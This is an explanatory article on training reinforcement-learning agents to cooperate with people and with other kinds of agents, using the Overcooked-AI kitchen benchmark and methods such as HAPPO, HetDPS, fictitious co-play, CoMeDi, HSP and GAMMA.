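# Cooperation between humans and artificial agents in large, mixed systems trained by reinforcement learning

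## What is a large mixed team of people and learning agents, and what counts as cooperation in it?

A mixed team is a group in which people and artificial agents work on the same task. The agents may be robots, drones, game characters or programs with no body. Engineers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. This method can train many agents at once. Adding people to the team is harder, because engineers can't train people this way and because people often want to change what the agents are doing during the task. One idea from 2018 is to give the agents a "goal map", an image that marks each agent's targets and that a person can read and change as the agents run. It was intended to make cooperation easier between people and agents in large systems with many kinds of agents. Researchers use the words "large", "mixed"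 and "cooperation" in several ways, so the meaning of that aim depends on how each word is defined.

### Agents, rewards and a cooking game

At each time step, an agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the task. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. The agent's return is the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives after fifty steps counts for about 12. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

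Much of the research on people and learning agents uses Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Every soup served earns both players 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still or "interact" with the tile in front, for instance to pick up an onion or put one down. If both cooks try to step onto the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups.

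The original game has five kitchens, and each makes a different demand on the pair:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages places one cook better for filling pots and the other better for delivering soup, so the pair gains by dividing the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between opposite corners around a loop, where they block each other unless they settle on a direction.
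- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is easy to miss: passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

These kitchens remain a standard test. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on agents that join unfamiliar teams, includes all five.

### The formal model

The general model of such a task is the partially observable Markov game. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines it by eight elements: the agents, the states, the observations, the actions, an observation function Ω for each agent, the transition functions T, a reward function r for each agent, and the discount factor γ.

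At each step of the game, the world is in a global state s, which combines the state of every agent with the state of everything else. In the kitchen, s holds the cooks' positions, what they carry, and the contents of pots and counters. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, drawn from Ωᵢ(· | s), and its policy πᵢ picks an action aᵢ. The actions of all agents form the joint action a. Each agent's own state then changes according to Tᵢ(· | s, a), which depends on the whole state and everyone's actions, so one cook can block another. The surroundings change according to their own transition function. Agent i then receives its reward, rᵢ(s, a). The game is "partially observable" because oᵢ may leave out part of s, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action.

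When all agents receive the same reward, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains that the problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and decentralised because each agent acts on its own local view. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Amato allows a local policy to use the agent's whole history of observations and actions, since an agent that reacts only to its latest observation can do arbitrarily worse. Memory also helps with an unfamiliar partner, whose habits become clear only over time.

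Dec-POMDPs are hard to solve even when they are tiny. Over H steps, an agent that can receive |O| different observations may face (|O|ᴴ − 1)/(|O| − 1) observation histories, and a deterministic policy has to assign an action to each. With two observations, two actions and three steps, one agent has 7 histories and 2⁷ = 128 policies. Two such agents have 16,384 joint policies, and five have about 34 billion. Learning algorithms do not try them all, and typical problems may be easier than the worst case, but the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents.

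### Five ways in which teammates differ

A team is heterogeneous, or mixed, when its members differ. Hu, Pu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of difference, each tied to an element of the Markov game. The agent examples in the first four rows below come from their test scenarios.

| Kind of heterogeneity | What differs | Between two agents | Between a person and an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What a member can observe, or how it observes it | Two agents receive their measurements in different orders | The person looks at a picture of the kitchen; the network reads a stack of grids |
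| Response transition | How the world and the joint action change the member's own state | One agent has a higher top speed | The person tires during a shift; the robot does not |
| Effect transition | How the member changes the rest of the world | One agent repels nearby objects, the other attracts them | The person can open a door that a small drone cannot |
| Objective | The reward function | Each agent has to reach a different landmark | The person wants tomato soup; the agent's reward favours onion soup |
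| Policy | Which action follows a given observation | In the same situation, one cook fetches an onion and the other a dish | The person changes habits during the game; the network stays fixed |

Under these definitions, two agents count as heterogeneous if they differ in even one state, however rare, so almost any team of separately built agents qualifies. Calling a system "mixed" therefore tells the reader little unless we also specify how its members differ and by how much. Hu, Pu and colleagues also propose a way to measure these differences.

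A person can differ from the agents in all five respects at once. Overcooked-AI captures only some of these differences. Both cooks have the same body and the same six actions, which mostly removes the two transition differences. The players can still differ in how they perceive the kitchen, how they decide and, sometimes, what they want. Success with people in this game therefore does not show that a method would work with a partner who moves at another speed or can do things that the agent cannot.

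People also differ from other teammates in ways that the five kinds don't cover. A designer can copy a neural network, place the copy in any situation and run it thousands of times, or retrain it if it turns out to be a poor partner. A designer can't do any of this with people, and data about them is scarce. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen. People's policies also change as they learn during play. Some participants in the study worked out which route an agent kept taking and stayed out of its way, so part of a team's success may come from the person adapting to the agent.

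### What "large" can mean

A warehouse with 500 identical robots is large in the number of agents. Because the robots are identical, they can all run the same policy, and a newcomer has only one kind of partner to understand. A team of ten robots of ten different types is much smaller, but it contains 45 different pairs, and any two robots that meet have to work together. A hospital ward where twelve people give instructions to one robot is large in the number of people, and the typical difficulty is that their instructions may conflict. A household robot that can carry out a thousand different instructions has a large set of goals, even if its owner is its only teammate.

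Success in one of these settings is little evidence of success in the others. Training the 500 robots does not show whether a robot can reconcile the wishes of twelve nurses, and a robot that follows a thousand instructions from its owner may still be unable to work beside nine machines of other makes. Researchers who make claims about "large mixed systems" need to state which of these quantities grew in the experiment and which stayed at one or two.

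Most experiments on human-AI teams have paired one person with one AI system. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experiments from 53 papers. Some experiments tried two team sizes, which made 58 team compositions, and 34 of these were one person and one AI system. The largest teams were one person with five to seven AI systems, and six to eight people with one AI system. No experiment put several people and several AI systems in the same team. The review probably misses relevant work, since it covers only papers up to April 2025 that use the phrase "human-AI team" in their title or keywords. Many studies of Overcooked-AI use the word "coordination" instead, though Overcooked-AI is also a two-player game.

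### One reward, or several aims

A high team return is only weak evidence that the members cooperate, although it is the obvious measure of cooperation when they share a reward. Carroll and colleagues make this point about earlier successes of teams of people and AI players in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, where the AI players may simply have been strong individually. Psychologists call interdependence "pooled" when each member adds to the result without interacting with the rest, and a pooled team can score well with no coordination. The Forced Coordination layout rules this out by design, because neither cook can serve a soup without the other.

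People often have aims of their own as well. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) allow for this in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, as long as these aims do not conflict with the objective that all teammates share. They give the example of a soccer forward whose contract pays for goals, and who may keep dribbling when passing more often would be better for the team.

The limit is not always easy to find. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked-AI with tomatoes as well as onions. Onion soup is the best strategy under the game's reward, but a person may dislike onions and pick up only tomatoes. An agent that had learned to maximise the game's reward still added onions to the person's tomatoes, and the mixed soup matched no order and was worth nothing.

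The person who wanted tomato soup may have been a poor player or a player with a different goal. A Dec-POMDP has a single reward, so it can only describe the person as a poor player, and the ideal agent in that model works around the person's "mistakes". A Markov game with separate rewards can represent a different goal, in which case an agent that works around the person has failed at its purpose. But using a Markov game does not settle the matter by itself. Hu, Pu and colleagues define the best joint policy as the one that maximises the sum of all agents' rewards. People do not come with reward functions, so the wish for tomato soup counts towards that sum only if somebody has written it down as one. When an experiment reports "better cooperation", the phrase may mean a higher game score or that the person got what they wanted, and in the tomato kitchen one can happen without the other.

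### Familiar partners and strangers

Cooperation also depends on whether the partners have trained together. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and its self-play score is the return it earns with them. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score of two trained pairs in a two-player game as the average of two returns, one from the first player of pair 1 playing with the second player of pair 2, and the other from the first player of pair 2 playing with the second player of pair 1. The returns from many training runs can be arranged in a square table, with a row for each run's first player and a column for each run's second player. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the average cross-play score.

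The gap between the two averages shows how far the agents rely on conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, and it works only if every partner follows it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score the full point. Agents that have not trained together, and each pick one of the nine at random, match once in nine tries, for an expected score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out. Self-play never leads agents to that lever, because copies of the same agent can easily coordinate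 on one worth the full point.

Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained by the same program that differ only in their random starting point. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this is too lenient by also varying technical details of the program, though still without human partners. For one algorithm in one cooperative game, average scores were 4.89 within a version of the program and 4.85 across versions, so the usual test was about as strict there.

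Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, with no further training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues add the condition that the partner must also have been designed to work with strangers. Ad hoc teamwork is the older and wider problem of designing an agent that can join unknown teammates without prior arrangement. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduces it with the example of a cycling accident in a foreign park, where several strangers rush to help without knowing who has a phone or who has learned first aid. To compare two agents, the paper proposes having each replace the same randomly chosen member of a team that can do the task, recording the team's score each time, and comparing the totals over many tasks and teams.

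Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all rewards are identical. Hu, Lerer and colleagues instead distinguish the two by whether the agent has time to learn about its partner during the game. Under either definition, a person is more like an ad hoc teammate than a zero-shot partner, because the person has not been prepared for this particular agent, learns during the game, and may not have exactly the same goals as the agent.

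## How are agents of different types trained together?

A team trained by reinforcement learning can use one neural network for all its agents, one for each agent, or one for each type of agent. The choice affects how much data training takes and which kinds of teamwork the agents can learn.

### One network, many networks, or one per type

Much of the research on cooperative agents relies on parameter sharing, in which all agents run one network (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2024, *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Every agent adds training data at each time step, which improves the policy they all use, and the network does not have to grow with the team. Parameter sharing works directly only when the agents receive the same kind of observation and have the same actions to choose from. Otherwise, engineers have to pad the inputs and outputs to a common size.

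Agents that share a network also can't reliably divide the work when they have the same observation, because they choose each action with the same probability. Zhong and colleagues show how much this can lower the score, using a game for an even number n of agents. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team scores 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate networks can score 1 every time. Agents with a shared network, and nothing to tell them apart, all choose 0 with the same probability θ, so their expected score is 2θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ². This is highest at θ = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.125 for four and about 0.002 for ten.

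Adding an identity number to each agent's observation is a common way to let a shared network learn a different behaviour for each agent. But the network then has to hold all of these behaviours, and learning for one agent can interfere with learning for another.

Separate networks remove these restrictions. The agents can have different sensors and actions, and they can still learn to behave alike if that is best. But separate networks need more training data, because each one learns only from its own agent's experience. In an experiment from *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025), eight agents each chose one of eight tasks, and the team scored 1 if they all chose the same task and 0 otherwise. Teams with a shared network and teams with separate networks can both reach the full score. After 12 million training steps, the teams with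 separate networks were still 0.75 behind on average, though the gap closes with more training.

One compromise is to train a separate network for each type of agent, so the drones in a team might share one network and the ground vehicles another. The engineer then has to know in advance which agents are alike, and the obvious types may be the wrong ones, since two identical robots may need different roles.

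### Training with a shared critic

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each one learn independently and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This often fails on harder tasks because the teammates are learning too. An action that worked well earlier in training may work badly once a teammate's policy has changed.

Centralised training with decentralised execution reduces this problem. During training, an extra network called the critic estimates the team's return, and it can use information that no single agent has, such as the full state of the game. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations, so the agents can act separately after training, without the critic.

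A standard algorithm of this kind is multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, or MAPPO. As Guo, Shi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Scalable Collaboration*, the agents share one policy network and learn with the help of a critic. The algorithm relies on the "advantage" of a joint action a in state s:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the team's expected return from state s under its current policies, and Q(s, a) is its expected return if the agents first take the joint action a. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep each update small, MAPPO's objective excludes any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion.

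### Why the agents update one after another

When agents with separate networks all update at once, each agent's update is calculated as if the others will stay the same. Zhong and colleagues use a small game to show how this can lower the team's score. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team scores 2 if their choices differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. If both start at 0, either agent could raise the score to 2 by switching alone, but if both switch at once, the score falls to −1.

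Suppose that each agent chooses 0 with probability 0.7, which gives an expected score of 0.75. For either agent, choosing 0 has an expected score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and choosing 1 has an expected score of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If both update at once, they both switch to 1 and the team scores −1, the worst possible result. If agent 1 updates first, agent 2 can take the change into account. Choosing 0 now gives the team 2 and choosing 1 gives it −1, so agent 2 chooses 0.

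The same idea works in larger games because the advantage of a joint action splits into one term per agent:

A(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ)

Each term is the benefit of one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and with the later agents acting as usual. If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive term, the joint action must be an improvement. Zhong and colleagues built several algorithms on this result. The one closest to MAPPO is heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation, or HAPPO, which repeats four steps:

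1. The team plays with its current policies, and the critic's estimates give the advantage of each recorded joint action.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent updates its policy, with the same limit on large changes as in MAPPO.
4. For each later agent, the algorithm multiplies the recorded advantages by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the earlier agents' actions. Actions that the earlier agents now prefer therefore count for more. The agent then makes its own update.

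Zhong and colleagues prove that the team's return never falls from one round to the next, and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone. The proofs assume that every agent sees the full state and solves each update exactly, but in practice the programs take a few approximate steps on sampled data. A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor result for the team. In the lever game described earlier, two agents are in a Nash equilibrium whenever they have settled on the same lever, whether it is the 0.9 lever or one of the nine better ones. A newcomer therefore can't infer from the guarantee which convention the team will have adopted.

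In experiments, HAPPO helped most when the agents had very different jobs. In one task, 17 agents each controlled a different part of a simulated human body. HAPPO learned to walk, while MAPPO with a shared network learned nothing useful. In simulated football, HAPPO scored in 97% of attempts at a simple passing drill and MAPPO in 95%. In a hard counterattack with more players and roles, HAPPO scored in 88% and MAPPO in 77%. On 15 maps of the battle game StarCraft, where most units on a team are similar, MAPPO had the higher median win rate on ten, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

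Most of these comparisons changed two things at once, since HAPPO both gave agents separate networks and updated them in turn. In three tasks with a pair of robot hands, agents had separate networks under both methods and HAPPO still did better than MAPPO, which suggests that updating in turn helps by itself. Separate networks also seem to help, since HAPPO did worse on a simulated walking robot when its agents had to share a network, and the loss was greater with six agents than with two. HAPPO took about 8 to 9% longer than MAPPO to run 10 million steps on two tasks.

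### Letting an algorithm decide who shares

Hu, Pu and colleagues propose a way to group agents without knowing their types in advance. Their five definitions only settle whether two agents differ, so for this purpose they measure by how much. Let F be any function that describes an agent, such as its observation function, its reward function or its policy. The heterogeneity distance between agents i and j is

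d(i, j) = ∫ D[Fᵢ(· | x), Fⱼ(· | x)] p(x) dx

In this formula, x is an input to the function, p(x) is the probability density of that input, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. So the distance is the average difference between the two agents over the situations that come up. If two cooks behave identically in 95% of situations and their policies are 2 units apart in the other 5%, the distance between them is 0.1.

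Checking every input is impossible, and engineers often don't know the function F, so Hu, Pu and colleagues estimate the distance from data. They first collect inputs and outputs while the agents train. They then train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a simple probability distribution and reconstructs the data from it. The network learns to reconstruct each agent's output if F is known, or to predict the output from the input and the agent's identity number if F is unknown. Either way, it produces a distribution for each agent and each input. Finally, they compare the distributions of every pair of agents and average the differences over the sampled inputs. For D they use the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

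To group agents, one method combines several kinds of difference between them into a single distance. The distance is based on a function that takes an agent's own state and action and gives its next state, next observation and reward. In a test with two groups of two agents, distances were much smaller within each group than between the groups, and the distance between the groups grew as the agents differed in more ways.

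The training algorithm HetDPS recalculates these distances at regular intervals and sorts the agents into clusters. The agents in each cluster share one network. The clustering method determines the number of clusters, so users don't have to specify how many types there are. To preserve what the agents have learned, HetDPS gives each new cluster the network of the old cluster it overlaps most. It copies the network when a cluster splits and combines the networks when clusters merge.

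Hu, Pu and colleagues compared HetDPS with seven other approaches, including full sharing and no sharing. In some tasks, 15 or 30 agents of three or five colours had to reach landmarks of their own colour, and in others the agents fought StarCraft battles. HetDPS was the best or close to the best on every task, with the same settings throughout. In the landmark tasks, the measured distances between agents closely matched their colours. In StarCraft, the distances matched the types of unit on the harder maps but often not on the easier ones. On one easy map, units of different types came to behave alike. Hu, Pu and colleagues also found that identical units sometimes took on different roles, so physical type is an unreliable guide to which agents should share a network.

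Training with HetDPS ran at 71% of the speed of full sharing, so the same number of steps took about 40% longer. Giving every agent its own network slowed training by only 5%. HetDPS makes most sense when the right grouping is hard to guess and data are harder to get than computing time.

### When different behaviour pays

Separate networks are only worthwhile if the agents need to behave differently. Amir and colleagues work out when this is the case for teams in which each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward. The "heterogeneity gain" is the best reward the team can get when the agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

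Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two goals. Each goal's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two goals' scores. The agents do best by specialising, with each putting all its effort into a different goal, so that both goals score 1 and the team's reward is 1. If the agents must behave identically, they do best by splitting their effort equally, but the team's reward is then only 0.5, so the gain from different behaviour is 0.5.

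Now suppose that contributions to a goal add up. Specialists still score 1, but so do two identical agents that each give half their effort to each goal, because each goal receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Specialists therefore no longer do better than identical agents. They do better again if agents cannot split their effort, because two identical agents then have to pick the same goal and leave the other with nothing.

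In general, whether agents gain from behaving differently depends on how a task's score changes when the same total effort is spread less evenly among them. If an uneven spread never raises the score, there is no gain, because replacing every agent's division of effort with the team's average gives each task the same total effort, spread evenly, and no task scores less. If an uneven spread always raises the score, there is a gain, except where the best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into one task. This second result requires a team reward that rises with every task score. If the reward depends only on the best-served goal, for example, all the agents can go to the same goal and none needs to specialise.

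These results concern a single decision with ideal choices. To see whether they hold for agents that learn and move about, Amir and colleagues trained teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network in three simulated games, and took the difference in return as the gain:

- In Multi-Goal-Capture, agents move towards goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is. Effort can therefore be split, for instance by standing halfway between two goals.
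- In tag, two agents chase two programmed opponents around obstacles. An agent's effort on an opponent is 1 once it has caught that opponent and 0 before then.
- In football, one agent should go for the ball while the other holds off a defender. The effort-based reward is only part of the total, and the rest depends on how the ball and the defender move.

The table gives the average gain and the standard deviation over repeated training runs. The games use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

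| How the team is rewarded | Worse goal, best contributor | Worse goal, average contribution | Average of goals, best contributor | Average of goals, average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Goal-Capture | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Tag | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
| Football | 1.76 ± 0.72 | not tested | 1.18 ± 0.11 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

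The results mostly fit the theory. Averaging the contributions to a goal affects the gain in the same way as adding them, so the second column corresponds to the case in which the gain vanished. It did vanish in Multi-Goal-Capture, where agents can split their effort, but it remained in tag, where they can't. The weakest result is the gain of 0.36 in tag, which is small compared with the variation between runs. In a larger game of tag, with eight chasers and three opponents, the two reward rules expected to favour different behaviour gave gains of 1.24 and 0.11. Three rules expected to give no gain produced differences from −0.20 to −3.71, so the teams with separate networks did worse than those with a shared one. Amir and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to slower learning.

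The theory is about whether agents should divide the work even when they are equally capable and interchangeable. It leaves out teams whose members differ in ability, such as a team in which only one robot can fly, where the agents need to behave differently whatever the reward.

### Different behaviour from the same network

Agents that share a network can still act differently if they observe different things. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok pointed this out in 2023, and Amir and colleagues tested it in Multi-Goal-Capture with the reward that most favours specialists. At first, agents with a shared network could not sense each other and tended to head for the midpoint between the goals. The researchers then gave the agents a sensor that detects nearby teammates and gradually increased its range. The advantage of separate networks shrank as the range grew, because agents with a shared network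 could now see where the others were and go to different goals.

Agents that share a network can therefore still divide labour, as long as they have enough information to tell their situations apart. Better sensors can partly replace separate networks, and the agents can still pool their data. An agent that chooses its role by watching its teammates may be more useful to a newcomer than one with a fixed role, although these experiments did not include newcomers.

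### The limit: every member has to be trainable

All of these methods require control over every agent's training. Parameter sharing puts the same network into every member of the team. HAPPO uses the probability that each earlier agent would take an action before and after its update, and HetDPS may replace an agent's network with another one during training. Engineers can't do any of this with a person. People also can't play enough games for this kind of training. A typical HAPPO run takes ten million steps, which would fill 25,000 games of Overcooked-AI, and recorded games between people are scarce.

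If a person joins only after the agents have been trained, the problem of conventions returns. In the example with two goals, specialists can score 1 in two ways, depending on who takes which goal, and agents that train together settle on one of these ways. If a person who joins later heads for the same goal as the agent, no one takes the other goal and the team scores 0.

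## Why do agents that cooperate with each other fail with people, and what training helps?

Suppose two cooks carry food around a loop too narrow for them to pass each other. They score 10 points if they walk in the same direction and 0 if they walk in opposite directions and block each other. An agent trained by self-play settles on one direction as its convention, say clockwise, and scores 10 with its copies. If half of the people it later meets walk clockwise and half walk anticlockwise, it averages 5 with them.

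Another agent might first watch which way its partner walks and then go the same way. If watching takes 1 point off its score, this agent scores 9 with everyone. When a share p of partners walk clockwise, the fixed agent averages 10p, so the watchful agent does better when p is below 90%. But in self-play the fixed agent scores higher, because its partner is a copy that always walks the same way, and watching it only loses a point. Most of the remedies change the training partners so that watching them raises the agent's score.

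### Why self-play works in Go but fails in a kitchen

Programs trained by self-play have beaten expert Go players without playing against people during training. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the person to follow the best plan, which would give each of them 8 points. If the person makes a mistake, each gets 1, the worst possible result.

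Competition also keeps training varied, because each player gains by finding a weakness in the other's current strategy. In a cooperative game, once two copies have a convention that works, neither gains by trying something else, so they see few of the situations that people create. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens in Cramped Room, the simplest of the original Overcooked-AI kitchens, when a person puts plates on several counters. The agents could still carry out every step of the recipe, but they often stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. So an agent can fail with people because it follows a different convention, or because it has never learned what to do in the situation at hand.

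The first human evidence came from Carroll and colleagues in 2019. They trained a network to predict a person's next action from recorded games (behaviour cloning), then trained an agent with that network as its partner. With real people, this agent scored higher than self-play agents in most kitchens, though the difference was significant only in some. Its advantage was larger when it played with a second cloned model, built from other recorded games, instead of a person.

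### Populations of simulated partners

Recorded games are scarce, so many later methods replace the human model with a partner population, a set of simulated partners. Researchers train one agent, the cooperator, to maximise its average return over the population:

J(π_C) = E[S(π_C, π_P)], with π_P drawn from the population

Here S(π_C, π_P) is the expected return when the cooperator's policy π_C plays with the partner's policy π_P. If half the partners in the loop walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, the watchful policy now scores higher, 9 to 5. If all of them walk clockwise, training with the population is no better than self-play.

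Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple way to build a varied population, called fictitious co-play or FCP. It has two stages:

1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end, which gave 96 partners.
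2. They trained the cooperator with partners drawn at random from this set. The partners no longer learned, so the cooperator had to adapt to them.

Partners trained from different starting points can develop different conventions, and the saved versions of each partner represent different levels of skill. When paired with a model trained to imitate human play, a cooperator that had trained with all the versions delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for one that had trained only with the finished versions. With untrained partners, which act more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Also giving the partners different kinds of network brought no further gain. A cooperator therefore needs practice with partners who play badly as well as with partners who follow other conventions.

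Strouse and colleagues then ran a study with 114 people. FCP agents scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population whose members all learned together, or with a model cloned from human play. The participants also preferred playing with the FCP agents.

Agents from separate training runs may still end up with similar habits, so other methods reward the population for being diverse. Maximum entropy population-based training, or MEP, adds a bonus to the partners' reward at each step. In the notation of Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the partners maximise the sum of

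γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π̄(· | sₜ)))

where π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, H is its entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. The entropy is high when the population as a whole spreads its choices over many actions. But partners can choose different actions without following different strategies, for instance by taking two equally short routes to the same pot.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that aims at conventions more directly by rewarding a new partner for scoring well with its own copy and badly with the existing partners. If an existing partner walks clockwise, the next one therefore does best by walking anticlockwise. However, a partner may learn to recognise strangers and sabotage the game. To discourage this, CoMeDi also trains partners to play well from positions that mismatched pairs have reached.

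In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents that did better than an expert human partner. The evidence is thin because the study used one kitchen and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

### Partners who want something else

All the partners described so far try to earn the game's reward, even if some do it badly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* adds partners with preferences of their own, such as the cook who wants tomato soup. Its method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), trains two agents together. One maximises the task reward R_t, and the other maximises a hidden reward R_w, a weighted sum of features of the play. Different weights produce partners with different biases. The researchers then train a cooperator with a population that includes these biased partners. They discard those that behave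 alike, because keeping the duplicates lowered the score in two of the three kitchens they tested.

Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely and preferred the HSP agent to the alternatives, which included FCP and MEP agents. They then played for the highest score. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all the methods scored about the same. HSP scored significantly higher in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions across the counter. In the kitchen with a distant supply of tomatoes, only HSP added tomatoes to a pot that already had some from a person. It did about as well as the others when people made onion soup.

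The agents scored similarly in Coordination Ring but behaved differently. Volunteers complained most about blocked paths, and only HSP made way for them. The other agents could not free themselves once they were stuck.

### Generating new partners

A population contains a fixed number of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead train a model that can produce a new partner for every game. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that HetDPS uses to compare agents. The encoder q reads the record of a game, τ, and summarises a player's style as a list of 16 numbers, z. The decoder p receives z and the game so far, and predicts that player's next action. Training minimises

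L = −E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far)] + β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term falls as the decoder gets better at predicting the player's actions. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal distribution. The researchers can then draw a random z from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder will play in a style that resembles, combines or falls between the styles in the data.

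The data can come from simulated partners or from people. When Liang and colleagues have a few human games, they first train the model on simulated play and then adjust the decoder to fit those games. They also average the z values of the human games and sample new partners near that average, so the cooperator spends more of its training with human-like partners.

In the study, 80 people played 60-second games with nine kinds of agent. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version with both onions and tomatoes. The table gives the average scores.

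| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, used directly | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, used directly | Multi-strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human games | not tested | 91.1 | not tested | 93.1 |

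GAMMA clearly improved results with the FCP and CoMeDi populations. With the MEP population, the gain was significant only in the harder kitchen. With human games alone, GAMMA helped slightly in Counter Circuit and made no significant difference in the other kitchen. Combining simulated and human play gave the highest average in both kitchens, but in the harder one the lead over the agent trained with a simple cloned model (93.1 against 85.3) could easily be due to chance.

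The low CoMeDi scores in the harder kitchen show how much GAMMA depends on its data. If one cook makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup, they can permanently ruin a pot, so CoMeDi avoids populations that contain both kinds of cook. Because its partners never used tomatoes, GAMMA's generative model had no examples of tomato cooking to learn from.

The study's results on human data also conflict with those of Strouse and colleagues, who found that FCP beat training with a cloned human model. In the table, FCP lost to it in both kitchens. The size of the data sets may explain some of this. Strouse and colleagues had 96 partners and five recorded games per kitchen, only half of which they used for training. Liang and colleagues had 24 FCP partners, and they started from about 15 recorded games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for the harder kitchen. Neither result settles whether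 simulated or human partners are better in general.

### Training in many kitchens

The methods so far vary the partner and keep the kitchen fixed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, do the reverse. Their agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a new environment m each time:

J(π_C) = E[S(π_C, π_C; m)], with m drawn from a large set of environments

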